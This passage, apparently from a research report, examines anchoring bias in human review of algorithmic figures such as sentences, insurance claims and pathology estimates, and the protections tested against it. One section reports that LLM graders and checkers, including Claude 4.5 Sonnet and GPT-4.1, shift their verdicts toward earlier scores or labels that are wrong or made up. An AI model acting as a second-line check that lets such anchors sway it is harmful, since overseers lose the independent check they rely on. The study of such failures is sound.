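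The records that UnitedHealth must now produce could change that, although much of their content may stay confidential. They cover the period before and after nH Predict's introduction and include the measures the company used to judge its coordinators. If they show when a target took effect or became stricter, an expert could check whether lengths of stay then moved closer to the forecasts. Anchoring would not easily explain a sudden shift among the same coordinators, with the same program and similar patients, because those coordinators had already been seeing the forecasts.

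## Do expertise, warnings or training protect the reviewer?

If an employer stops penalising overrides, a reviewer can depart from the number but may still be anchored on it. Courts and insurers often assume that an experienced professional who knows a figure is only a guide will treat it as one. Researchers have tested that assumption, along with warnings, rewards, training and several ways of arguing against a number.

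### Experience and knowledge

In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took undergraduates and experienced estate agents through the same house with the same information pack but varied the asking price, as Expected Value's *Anchoring Bias* describes. Both groups valued the house more highly when the asking price was higher. Daniel Kahneman, in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), puts the anchoring index at 0.41 for the agents and 0.48 for the students. The students admitted that the asking price had influenced them, but the agents denied it.

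An asking price normally carries some information, and the agents had no reason to suspect that researchers had altered it. An anchoring index of 0.41 therefore doesn't prove that they reasoned badly. Their denial that the price influenced them is more worrying, because people can't correct for an influence they don't notice.

Lawyers and judges don't seem much better protected from anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, describes its evidence that legal expertise affects anchoring as only preliminary.

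Knowledge of the subject may protect reviewers more than professional experience does. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, people who felt they knew more about a question anchored less on it. This fits the finding that anchoring grows with the range of values that seem plausible, since knowledge should narrow that range. Years in a profession don't necessarily narrow it. For example, Englich's judges disagreed widely about identical files. But the metastudy measured knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so another difference between participants could explain the result.

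Röseler and colleagues found that most tests of individual susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable, so courts can't easily recruit people who resist anchors.

### Pathologists with an AI estimate

The tumour-cell experiment by Rosbach and colleagues tested experts with a working AI system. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. Their average reliance on the AI was 0.51, on a modified version of the weight of advice:

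reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The modified weight of advice always falls between 0 and 1, but it counts movement away from the advice as reliance on it. If a pathologist first says 40%, the AI says 60% and the final answer is 30%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but the modified weight is 0.25. A regression that avoids this problem gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and the pathologist's first estimate 0.55.

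The AI's estimate influenced the pathologists even when it was less accurate than their own. Its weight was 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away. The pathologists apparently recognised some of the bad advice but could not disregard it completely.

Both weights may be too high, because nobody repeated the task without the AI. Suppose the true figure is 40%, a pathologist first estimates 60%, and the AI's figure is 42%. The pathologist might estimate 45% on a second look two weeks later even if the AI had no influence. The formula would still give a reliance of 15/18, or 0.83. The screen also showed which cells the AI had detected, so some pathologists may have revised their estimates because of that evidence rather than the number.

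Nor is it clear that the pathologists relied on the AI too much. The AI was closer to the truth in 297 of the 531 cases where one estimate was better, or 56%. If both sets of errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the chance that the AI is closer is

(2/π) × arctan(r/m)

where r and m are again the standard deviations of the reviewer's and the model's errors. A chance of 56% means that r is about 1.2 times m, which gives a warranted weight of about 0.59. The pathologists' actual weight was lower. However, the AI was very accurate on about half the images and often far off on the rest. Occasional large errors raise m without changing the 56% much, so the true warranted weight could be well below 0.59.

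Pathologists' average error fell with the AI's help, but the results were less favourable around the 25% minimum of tumour cells that laboratories need for one common DNA test. Pathologists switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a right answer in 38.

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-level scale of experience, so people with more than 15 years scored about 0.18 lower than equally confident people with less than five. Only two participants had less than five years, though. Lower reliance also isn't necessarily better, because, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, experienced pathologists may make too little use of accurate advice.

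Reliance on the AI was slightly lower when people were more confident in their unaided estimate, and higher when they were more confident while using the AI. In the second case, the reliance may have caused the confidence, since people may feel surer of an answer because it agrees with the AI.

In half the cases, pathologists had only ten seconds per image, and the AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. But time pressure increased their average unaided error from 13.6 percentage points to 15.3, which raises the error variance by about 27%. A warranted weight of 0.50 without time pressure would therefore rise to 1.27/2.27, or 0.56. The pathologists' extra reliance on the AI was about as large as their loss of accuracy justified, although the increase in unaided errors was only just statistically significant.

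Time pressure still made pathologists' errors larger when they abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. Their average error in those cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, although there were 19 such cases in each condition.

### Looking for reasons against the number

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer took an ageing car to German mechanics and dealers and asked them to value it. The experimenter first mentioned a value of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. Experts who heard the higher value gave estimates about 1,040 marks higher, an anchoring index of roughly 0.47. When the experimenter asked other experts for arguments against the value he had mentioned, their estimates differed by only about 350 marks, an index of 0.16. Giving counterarguments therefore removed about two thirds of the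 effect.

Only about 60 experts took part, divided among four groups, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. *Designing to Debias* (Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues, 2020) supports the basic result with a larger sample of 1,221 British public managers and employees, whose ratings of an employee's performance can drift toward the previous year's rating. A brief prompt to consider the opposite reduced anchoring, though the benefit seemed to depend on the context. Debiasing also reduced anchoring in the metastudy and was associated with smaller anchoring effects in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, but both results concern debiasing in general.

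Asking people for counterarguments may work for a different reason than the inventors of this remedy thought. They expected it to remind people of facts that the anchor had led them to overlook. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) reported failures to replicate a key result of that theory, and the metastudy's results also fit other theories better. People may simply take the request as a hint that the number is wrong. If so, the request could become less effective once it appears on every screen.

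Requiring reviewers to argue against every recommendation could also make them less accurate, even as it makes them less anchored, when the recommendations are good. In the burglary example, the program's recommendation warranted a weight of 0.69, which reduced the standard deviation of the judge's error to 3.3 months. If looking for objections cut that weight by two thirds, to 0.23, the standard deviation would rise to 4.7 months, which is worse than using the program alone.

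### Warnings, rewards and accountability

A warning is the easiest protection to give and one of the least effective. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated three well-known experiments with 657 participants. They found no evidence that warning people changed the anchoring effect, whether the experimenter supplied the anchor or people thought of it themselves. Rachlinski and colleagues also conclude from earlier work that warnings do little. One likely reason is that even people who believe the warning don't know how far the number has moved their judgment, so they can't tell how much to correct.

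The evidence for rewards is also weak. Like the metastudy, *Anchoring in economics* found no clear effect of financial incentives.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a bonus makes people better at checking an AI's figures. In the experiment, 2,784 online workers compared greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, with tables from company reports. Half could win £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus did not improve accuracy. It was small, but workers may have lacked knowledge more than motivation. They caught 82% of misspelled figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules.

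Holding people accountable can help or hurt, depending on what they think their audience wants. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. An adjuster whose manager penalises departures from the software's figure already knows what the manager wants. Requiring reviewers to explain only their overrides has the same drawback, because those who accept the number don't have to justify it.

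### Training

Training has produced some of the longer-lasting reductions in bias. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people play a computer game or watch a video about common biases. In two experiments, one of which covered anchoring, the game reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% at both times. The game probably worked better because it let people practise and gave them personal feedback.

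These percentages combine anchoring with other biases, so the benefit for anchoring alone could be smaller. The participants also answered test questions, whereas a judge with forty cases to hear in a morning has less time to recall the training. Even a trained judge still has to decide how much weight to give a useful recommendation. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the legal research, debiasing seemed to limit anchoring, but the data are too scarce to base policy on.

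### Can a second number cancel the first?

Researchers disagree about whether counter-anchors work. Rachlinski and Wistrich write on The Volokh Conspiracy that they are ineffective because decision makers focus on one of the available anchors. In 2015, however, the two had argued with Guthrie that competing anchors should stabilise awards. In the experiment with German law students, both sides' demands moved the average sentence.

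The two positions are compatible if some students followed the prosecution's demand and others the defence's, as the German researchers inferred. Both demands would then move the average even though no student balanced the two. A defendant would gain from a counter-anchor on average, but the outcome in any one case would still depend on which number the judge happened to follow.

The German figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Suppose every student followed only one side, a share p followed the prosecution, and each extra month in the demand they followed added w months to the sentence a student gave. The average sentence would then rise by p × w for each extra month the prosecution demanded and by (1 − p) × w for each extra month the defence demanded. The measured effects were 0.29 and 0.37 respectively, so w would be 0.66 and p 0.44.

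With demands of 153 and 27 months, students who followed the prosecution and students who followed the defence would then give average sentences 83 months apart (0.66 × 126). That gap alone would produce a standard deviation of about 41 months (83 × √(0.44 × 0.56)). The actual standard deviations were 31 and 28 months, depending on the order of the demands. Unless the simple model is badly wrong, at least some students must therefore have blended the two demands. Researchers could settle this by giving each judge a series of cases, varying both demands independently, and estimating how much weight the judge puts on each demand.

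The disagreement is also partly about what it means for a counter-anchor to work. Campbell, Chao and colleagues tested defence strategies against a plaintiff's demand and found that none was an effective antidote to a high one. ALFA International's *Anchors Away* (2026), a seminar paper for defence lawyers, cites the same research as showing that a counter-figure reduced awards by 43% compared with ignoring damages. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a counter-figure can reduce an award substantially without cancelling the anchor's effect. If a high demand produces an award of $1 million and a modest one $200,000, a counter-figure that cuts the larger award by 43% still leaves it at $570,000, nearly three times the smaller one.

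Campbell and colleagues found that defence lawyers did not hurt their case on liability by naming a figure, though lawyers often hesitate to do so because it might sound like an admission. But ALFA International also lists a 2006 study in which a counter-figure had no effect on damages, so it is unsettled how much naming one helps.

### Reference amounts

Another proposal is to give reviewers meaningful figures, such as awards in comparable cases. Rachlinski and colleagues tried this with 242 Ohio judges, 226 of whom named an award for a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm. Each judge read one of three versions of the teacher's testimony, in which he said that a victim like him had won $150,000 on a court television show, said that the victim had won $10 million, or mentioned the show without an amount. Half the judges also read about three real awards: $214,000 for a lost thumb, $1.05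 million for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and $11 million for quadriplegia with severe brain damage.

| Amount mentioned from the television show | Median award without the real awards | Median award with the real awards |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| None | $750,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $10 million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The real awards in the reference cases halved the gap between the highest and lowest medians, from $500,000 to $250,000. But the gap between the average awards hardly changed, at $742,000 without the reference cases and $762,000 with them. The cases also raised awards generally and didn't remove the effect of the low anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues call the attempt partly successful at best.

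Results with mock jurors are more encouraging. *From Meaning to Money* reports that meaningful numbers helped jurors choose awards that matched their sense of how serious the injury was. In *Numeracy in the Jury Box*, such numbers had benefits similar to those of being good with numbers, including awards that varied less.

The Ohio result suggests that reference amounts are themselves anchors, so whoever selects them can influence the general level of awards, much as an insurer does by tuning its claims software. Palo Alto University's summary proposes giving decision-makers the average award for the type of case. An average is harder to manipulate than three chosen examples, but a few enormous awards can pull it far above what most claimants receive. The three awards the Ohio judges read average about $4.1 million, but their median is $1.05 million. A court could instead show the median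 and the range of the middle half of past awards, though this would not correct any error common to those awards.

### Does it matter that a machine produced the number?

People sometimes give a number more weight because it comes from a machine, which researchers call *algorithm appreciation*. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice. The weight of advice was about 0.45 when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm and 0.30 when they attributed it to other people. Because only the label differed, this is clear evidence that the source matters.

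Their other experiments included professionals who make forecasts regularly. Expertise protected these professionals from the algorithm's influence, but relying on it less than laypeople did made them less accurate.

The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, often appears after people see a program make mistakes. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had watched an algorithm err became less willing to use it, even though it outperformed humans. Appreciation and aversion are compatible because people may expect a program to be accurate, then judge its mistakes more harshly than a person's.

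Mistakes make reviewers averse to an AI's figures only if the reviewers notice them. Beck and colleagues showed workers three AI figures that were either all correct or all wrong, which made no clear difference to how the workers treated the next seven. The workers received no feedback on their answers, and many real reviewers don't either. A judge rarely learns that a recommended sentence was too long, so this aversion may seldom develop.

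General attitudes to AI made more difference. Sceptical workers missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, which favours sceptics. If scepticism led a worker to catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong figures and reject 5 points more of the right ones, accuracy would rise by about 3.6 points with this mix, but fall by about 4.3 points if only 5% of the figures were wrong.

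Rosbach and colleagues observe that their pathologists gave the AI's advice more than the 30% weight people usually give human advice. But people tend to give human advice too little weight, so 30% is a poor standard for how much weight to give a good program.

### Which protections have the best evidence?

The strongest evidence is for considering the opposite, which was tested in an experiment with working experts and a much larger one with public managers. Training ranks second. Its effects lasted for months, but the studies measured anchoring together with other biases. Knowledge of the subject ranks third because the evidence for it is only correlational. A professional title is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

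Counter-anchors and reference amounts rank lower as protections. Both clearly change decisions, but they move a reviewer closer to the right answer only if the added number is a good one. The evidence for accountability is weaker still and depends on the audience. Rewards and warnings rank last because several large studies found little or no benefit.

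## Does it help to estimate first, or to show the number differently?

Looking for reasons against a number works only if the reviewer makes the effort. A court or insurer can also change when the software shows its number and what appears beside it. The simplest change is the *estimate-first procedure*, which requires reviewers to record their own figure before seeing the model's.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes an estimate-first protocol for accountants. They write down their conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence before the screen shows the model's answer. This should help if Strack and Mussweiler's memory-based account of anchoring is right, but the accountant's own figure could also become an anchor. The paper leaves open whether the protocol would reduce harmful reliance on the model or reinforce a mistaken first answer.

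### One file under both orders

In the burglary case, the judge would choose 24 months alone, and the program recommends 36. When the recommendation is on the first page of the file, the judge gives it a weight of two thirds and imposes 32 months. If the judge instead writes down 24 before seeing the 36, and then gives the recommendation a weight of 0.3, the average in ordinary advice experiments, the sentence is 27.6 months. Estimating first shortens the sentence by 4.4 months in this example.

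Whether estimating first improves the sentence depends on how accurate the program's recommendation is. If the right sentence is 34 months, estimating first increases the error from 2 months to 6.4. But it reduces the error from 7 months to 2.6 if a clerk has entered someone else's conviction and the right sentence is 25 months.

The table shows the result over many cases, assuming the judge's own errors have a standard deviation of 6 months and are independent of the program's.

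| Standard deviation of the program's error (months) | Final error, number shown at once | Final error, estimate first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

With these weights, the two orders are equally accurate when the program is about as unreliable as the judge. Estimating first protects against a bad program but reduces accuracy when the program is good. The drop in the program's weight from two thirds to 0.3 is only an assumption, though, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the order matters.

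### What happened when researchers changed the order

In a second 2019 experiment, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen asked 1,156 online workers how likely defendants were to miss court or be rearrested, and 732 how likely borrowers were to default. They compared six conditions, including one with no algorithm, one with the algorithm's prediction pre-filled in the form, and one where people made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Estimating first produced the most accurate predictions in both settings, though some of the gain may have come from thinking about each case twice. People didn't rely more on the algorithm when it was more accurate under any of the six conditions.

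*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found no such advantage. Workers predicted whether offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested, with help from a tool that was right about 66% of the time. They did almost equally well whether they made an estimate before or after seeing the tool's prediction. Those who estimated first ended up closer to the tool's predictions, which is the opposite of what anchoring predicts. Perhaps being asked to revise their answers made them think the answers needed revising. The typical assessment also took about 10 seconds, so many workers may not have had a strong opinion of their own.

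*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-analyses that experiment and disputes the conclusion that the two orders were equivalent. Estimating first can bring people's overall reliance closer to the right level, but it doesn't necessarily help them tell when the tool is likely to do better than they would. This is a serious limitation because a judge needs to give less weight to wrong recommendations, and a procedure that lowers the weight of every recommendation doesn't achieve this.

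The same limitation appeared among professionals. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, and eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing them. The AI gave a confidence level for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle.

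The triangle is a good test of independence because it added almost no information. The radiologists could already see the percentages, and a finding at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59%. Yet among radiologists who saw the AI at once, the share who reported a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points at the threshold, compared with 11 in the estimate-first group. The estimate-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI, so the triangle probably can't explain all 11 points. Some of that jump may reflect differences between the X-rays just above and just below the threshold, so the triangle's effect on the other group may be nearer 13 points than 24.

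The order mattered mainly for findings that posed no immediate danger to the animal. Radiologists presumably took more care over the dangerous ones.

Estimating first made the radiologists less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. On findings that experts usually agree about, radiologists who estimated first were 94% accurate when the AI was right, compared with 96% for those who saw its answer immediately. When the AI was wrong, they were 66% accurate, compared with 62%. Taken at face value, these differences mean that estimating first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, it was wrong about 6% of the time. The differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists, but they give no reason to expect a net gain from estimating first with an AI this accurate.

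The procedure took no extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But when their provisional diagnosis conflicted with the AI's, the radiologists changed it only about 5% of the time, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They also found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three crimes and rate the probability of each defendant's guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third wrongly. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But when the first group then saw the assessment and had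 to confirm or change their own rating, only 43% finished with the right answer, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

Few people simply accepted the AI's mistake. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 ended with the AI's answer and 32 with the right one, so the other 32 must have settled on "medium". Most of the wrong answers were therefore compromises. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had similar results. About 30% of each group gave the right final answer in all three cases that the AI got wrong.

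In these experiments, estimating first protected the initial estimate from the AI's influence, but not everyone kept that estimate. The radiologists did and the Spanish participants did not, possibly because only the radiologists were experts. Agudo and colleagues suggest instead that a person judge first, the AI give a second opinion, and somebody else resolve any disagreement.

### Delaying the number or keeping it back

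Software can also make reviewers wait for the number or request it. Designers call these methods *cognitive forcing functions*, a term that also covers estimating first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such functions reduced overreliance on an AI more than explanations of its advice did. People who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others, and people tended to like and trust a system less when its design helped them perform better. A vendor that chooses a design by user satisfaction may therefore choose a less effective one. Fogliato and colleagues note that forcing functions took extra time in other studies, though not in their own.

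Extra time after the number appears might also help. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues gave workers between 10 and 25 seconds per case to predict students' results, and included AI errors that the workers knew enough to correct. Beck and colleagues summarise the result as stronger anchoring when time is short. But Collins's objection that the experimenters had misled the workers about the AI's accuracy also applies here.

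A program could show its number only when it is likely to help. In Dane County, the best rule was to show the Public Safety Assessment only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag. But a commissioner who learns the rule will know that a defendant without a printout is probably low-risk. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem by not tying when the AI withholds advice to any one rule, such as its uncertainty. This is harder for a court that wants the benefit of selective advice.

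The most thorough way to withhold the AI's answer is never to show it to the person. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines a procedure in which a person and an AI assess each case independently, and a human not exposed to the AI's influence approves the final choice. This was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. In a comparison covering more than 50,000 human choices, it was also more accurate than giving them advice with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. According to the researchers, people who are given advice can't distinguish good advice from bad well enough, and they follow advice too little overall.

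A calculation shows why the exception arises. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, with independent errors. When the first person and the AI disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The first person and the AI would disagree in 38% of cases, and the final answer would be right 83% of the time. If people were right only half the time, the final answer would be right 65% of the time, well below the AI's 80%.

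The procedure suits yes-or-no questions better than numeric ones, because two people assessing a claim will almost never name the same dollar amount. An insurer would have to define agreement as a range, such as a gap of less than 10%. Alternatively, a fixed formula could combine the two recorded figures. That would remove anchoring entirely, but a judge might reasonably object to having a formula determine the sentence.

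### Ranges, uncertainty and explanations

To decide how much weight to give a program's recommendation, a reviewer needs to know how reliable the program is. A single figure such as 36 months doesn't show this, but a range could. Suppose the program's range contains the right sentence 95% of the time and its errors follow a bell curve. A range of 28 to 44 months then implies a standard deviation of about 4 months, and a judge whose own standard deviation is 6 months should give the midpoint a weight of 0.69. A range of 16 to 56 months has the same midpoint but implies a standard deviation of about 10 months, so the weight should fall to 0.26.

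It is doubtful that judges would make that adjustment. Green and Chen found that people could not judge how accurate the algorithm was or adjust their reliance to match, although their algorithm gave single percentages rather than ranges. The ends of a range may also become anchors. A judge inclined to impose 24 months might move to 28 to be inside the range, and feel that the program had confirmed the sentence. Presenting a range is more honest than presenting a single number, which is a good reason to do it, but it has not yet been proven to protect against anchoring.

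Explanations are more clearly useful for preventing double counting. If the Malaysian program listed the facts behind its figure, a magistrate would know that it had already allowed for a defendant's steady job. Green and Chen tested an explanation that named the features that had raised or lowered the predicted risk. People who saw it predicted more accurately than people with no algorithm, but less accurately than those who estimated first.

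Other explanations do little to help anyone detect an error. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) describes a pension experiment in which some participants see a recommended portfolio with a paragraph on how it balances higher-return products against more stable ones, but a poor portfolio could come with an equally fluent paragraph.

### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also help people examine the evidence without telling them what to conclude. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared this approach with AI recommendations in an experiment where 290 British participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no help, one got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and one could explore the evidence and its uncertainty without a recommendation. A fourth group got a recommendation with an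 explanation and uncertainty cues, and a fifth got a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the kinds of mistake did. *Signal detection theory* separates a person's ability to tell real themes from false ones, called sensitivity, from the amount of evidence they require before saying yes, called the criterion. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

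criterion = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

People with a lower criterion say yes on weaker evidence. The baseline criterion was 1.16. Recommendations lowered it by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations and uncertainty cues lowered it by 0.34, the largest drop. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference.

Suppose a person's sensitivity is 1. A drop of 0.34 would raise the share of false themes they accept from about 5% to 9%, and the share of real themes from 25% to 37%. An employer who checked only overall accuracy could miss the change.

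Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Their experts were members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle. The experts were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their criterion for calling a theme real was no different from the novices'. The result fits earlier evidence that expertise gives little protection, though it doesn't show how a forensic analyst or a judge would behave.

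A lower criterion is not always worse. Without help, participants were so cautious that they probably missed most of the real themes, and a criterion nearer zero would better balance misses and false alarms. The same shift would be dangerous in a criminal investigation, where a false match can put an innocent person in prison. We can't attribute the lower criterion to sensible use of the AI's information, because that should have raised sensitivity, which did not differ significantly between the groups.

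Exploring the evidence took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone. It would also be harder to arrange for sentencing and injury claims. A program could show a judge similar past cases, but the sentences in those cases could also act as anchors, as the reference awards given to Ohio judges did.

### Can a second AI check the first?

An insurer might ask a second AI to review the first one's figure. If both learned from the same data, they may make the same errors, as the contractor's and the insurer's programs might. The second can also lose its independence by reading the first one's answer.

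In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight language models graded 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition the prompt also gave an attempt number and a made-up earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average grade fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Both models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may do better, but the effect did not shrink steadily with size among the three Llama models tested.

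Part of this may be reasonable inference. Nobody told the models that the earlier scores were random, and a failing score normally suggests poor work. In a close study of one story, GPT-4.1 marked the text down by about as much after an earlier score of 1.0 as after 3.9. That looks more like a response to the failing score than a pull toward a particular number.

The researchers also tried two remedies on GPT-4.1 with a single summary. The table gives the change in the average grade when earlier scores were present, and the anchoring index for the size of the earlier score.

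| Added instruction | Change in average grade | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Reason step by step | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Disregard earlier scores | −0.46 | −0.01 |

Step-by-step reasoning made the model rely more on the earlier score. The warning stopped the size of that score from affecting the grade, but the presence of a score still lowered the grade.

Kapetanovic and colleagues then studied a company's system for checking whether marketing messages follow the rules. An earlier program had misclassified 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw only the message and 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label, a 48% reduction. When the researchers added false labels to messages that the earlier program had classified correctly, accuracy fell from 76% to 68%. A warning prevented that fall, but even with the warning, showing the wrong label reduced corrections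 in the first set from 30% to 23%. These figures come from one model and one company's data.

A person's opinion can have the same effect on an AI, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. The AI in that study had instructions to ask inexperienced clinicians whether they wanted to share their assessment before it began its "independent analysis". If a doctor shares a mistaken diagnosis, the AI may seem to confirm it.

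A second AI can therefore be a useful check only if it gets the file without the first figure, and ideally without the reviewer's. Estimating first makes at least as much sense for the AI as for the person, and it is easier to arrange because restarting a program takes little effort.

### The dice experiment on a machine

Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, adapted the German dice experiment for Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text. Jev read a line stating the total of two dice, then a shoplifting case, and rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Across 500 responses for each total, its sentences averaged 6.25 months after a 3 and 6.55 after a 9. Dividing the 0.30-month difference by the 6-point difference between the totals gives an anchoring index of 0.05, about an eighth of the 0.42 for the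 German junior lawyers.

The comparison favors Jev because the lawyers had written the total down as the prosecutor's demand, whereas Jev read only that somebody had thrown two dice. The experiment is also famous, and success on famous tests may not carry over to new cases. For example, Jev solved a classic probability problem in all 500 responses but got an adapted version wrong in all 500. Even with these advantages, a plainly irrelevant number had a small but measurable effect on the sentence Jev chose.

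Real files contain numbers that appear much more authoritative, such as the prosecutor's demand or the insurer's offer. The tests with Jev's dice and the random grades did not examine such numbers directly, but a model that reads one seems likely to sometimes shift its own recommendation toward it.

Suppose that each extra month in the prosecutor's demand adds 0.3 months to the program's figure and 0.29 months to the judge's own estimate, the latter being the effect on the German students' sentences. If the demand rises by 12 months, the program's figure rises by 3.6 months and the judge's estimate by 3.5. A judge who gives the program's figure a weight of 0.69 will then impose about 3.6 months more. If the program's figure did not depend on the demand, the increase would be only 1.1 months. A judge who sees that the program's figure is close to the prosecutor's demand cannot tell that the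 demand influenced it.

A prosecutor's demand may contain information about the case, but the judge hears it anyway and can weigh it openly. The same goes for a claimant who asks a chatbot whether $10,000 is a fair offer for a neck injury. The claimant would do better to describe the injury, ask what the claim is worth, and mention the offer afterwards.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions, to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to be wary of promoting its own views. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to steer users toward the models' own agendas and to express uncertainty where it matters.

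Applying these general principles to a number takes some interpretation. A model that followed them might ask an adjuster for an estimate before offering its own, or give a range. But someone who asks what a claim is worth usually wants a figure, and a model that withheld it to encourage independent thinking would often be unhelpful. The principles also govern only the model's behaviour. The company that builds the claims software decides where the figure appears on the screen and whether the adjuster sees it before opening the medical records.

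### Procedures worth adopting

The best-supported change is to keep assessments separate until each is on record, whether they come from a person, a program or a second program. The mildest version is to have reviewers estimate before they see the program's number. This makes most sense where the program is no more accurate than its reviewers or its accuracy is unknown. Where the program is clearly more accurate, the X-ray study suggests that reviewers will stick to their own answers and lose some of its benefit.

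Unlike ordinary review, estimating first also lets reviewers override the AI without extra work, because they have already written down a figure of their own. Beck and colleagues found that workers accepted more of an AI's wrong figures when they had to supply a correction for each one they rejected.

Ranges are easier to justify as an honest way to present an estimate than as a way to reduce anchoring. Explanations show people what a program has already counted, but do little to stop them from relying on it too much. A second AI that has read the first one's answer provides little check on it, and telling the second AI to ignore that answer doesn't work reliably.

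Most of this evidence comes from people in their first hour with a new system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how behaviour changes with repeated use. An adjuster with many claims to close may soon learn that typing any figure makes the program's number appear, and stop making a real estimate first.

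## What do rules on human review require, and how could independence be tested?

Legal rules on human review usually require a qualified person with the authority to change the AI's number, and sometimes require that person to know the danger of trusting it too much. None of the main rules requires an institution to find out how much the number influences its decisions. Estimate-first procedures have a similar weakness, because an adjuster can comply by typing a random figure just to make the program's number appear.

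### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. A company that supplies a "high-risk" AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them "remain aware" that they may tend to rely or over-rely on the output automatically, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support.

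"Over-relying" is broad enough to include anchoring, but the experiments on warnings found that being aware of a bias gives little protection against it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty is hard to enforce, and that its focus on suppliers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn about automation bias in the manual but can't reduce a judge's caseload.

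The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that helps a court apply the law to a set of facts, which should cover a program that recommends sentences. The list also includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. It does not include the valuation of injury or property claims, so a European insurer could probably use a program like Colossus without having to comply with Article 14.

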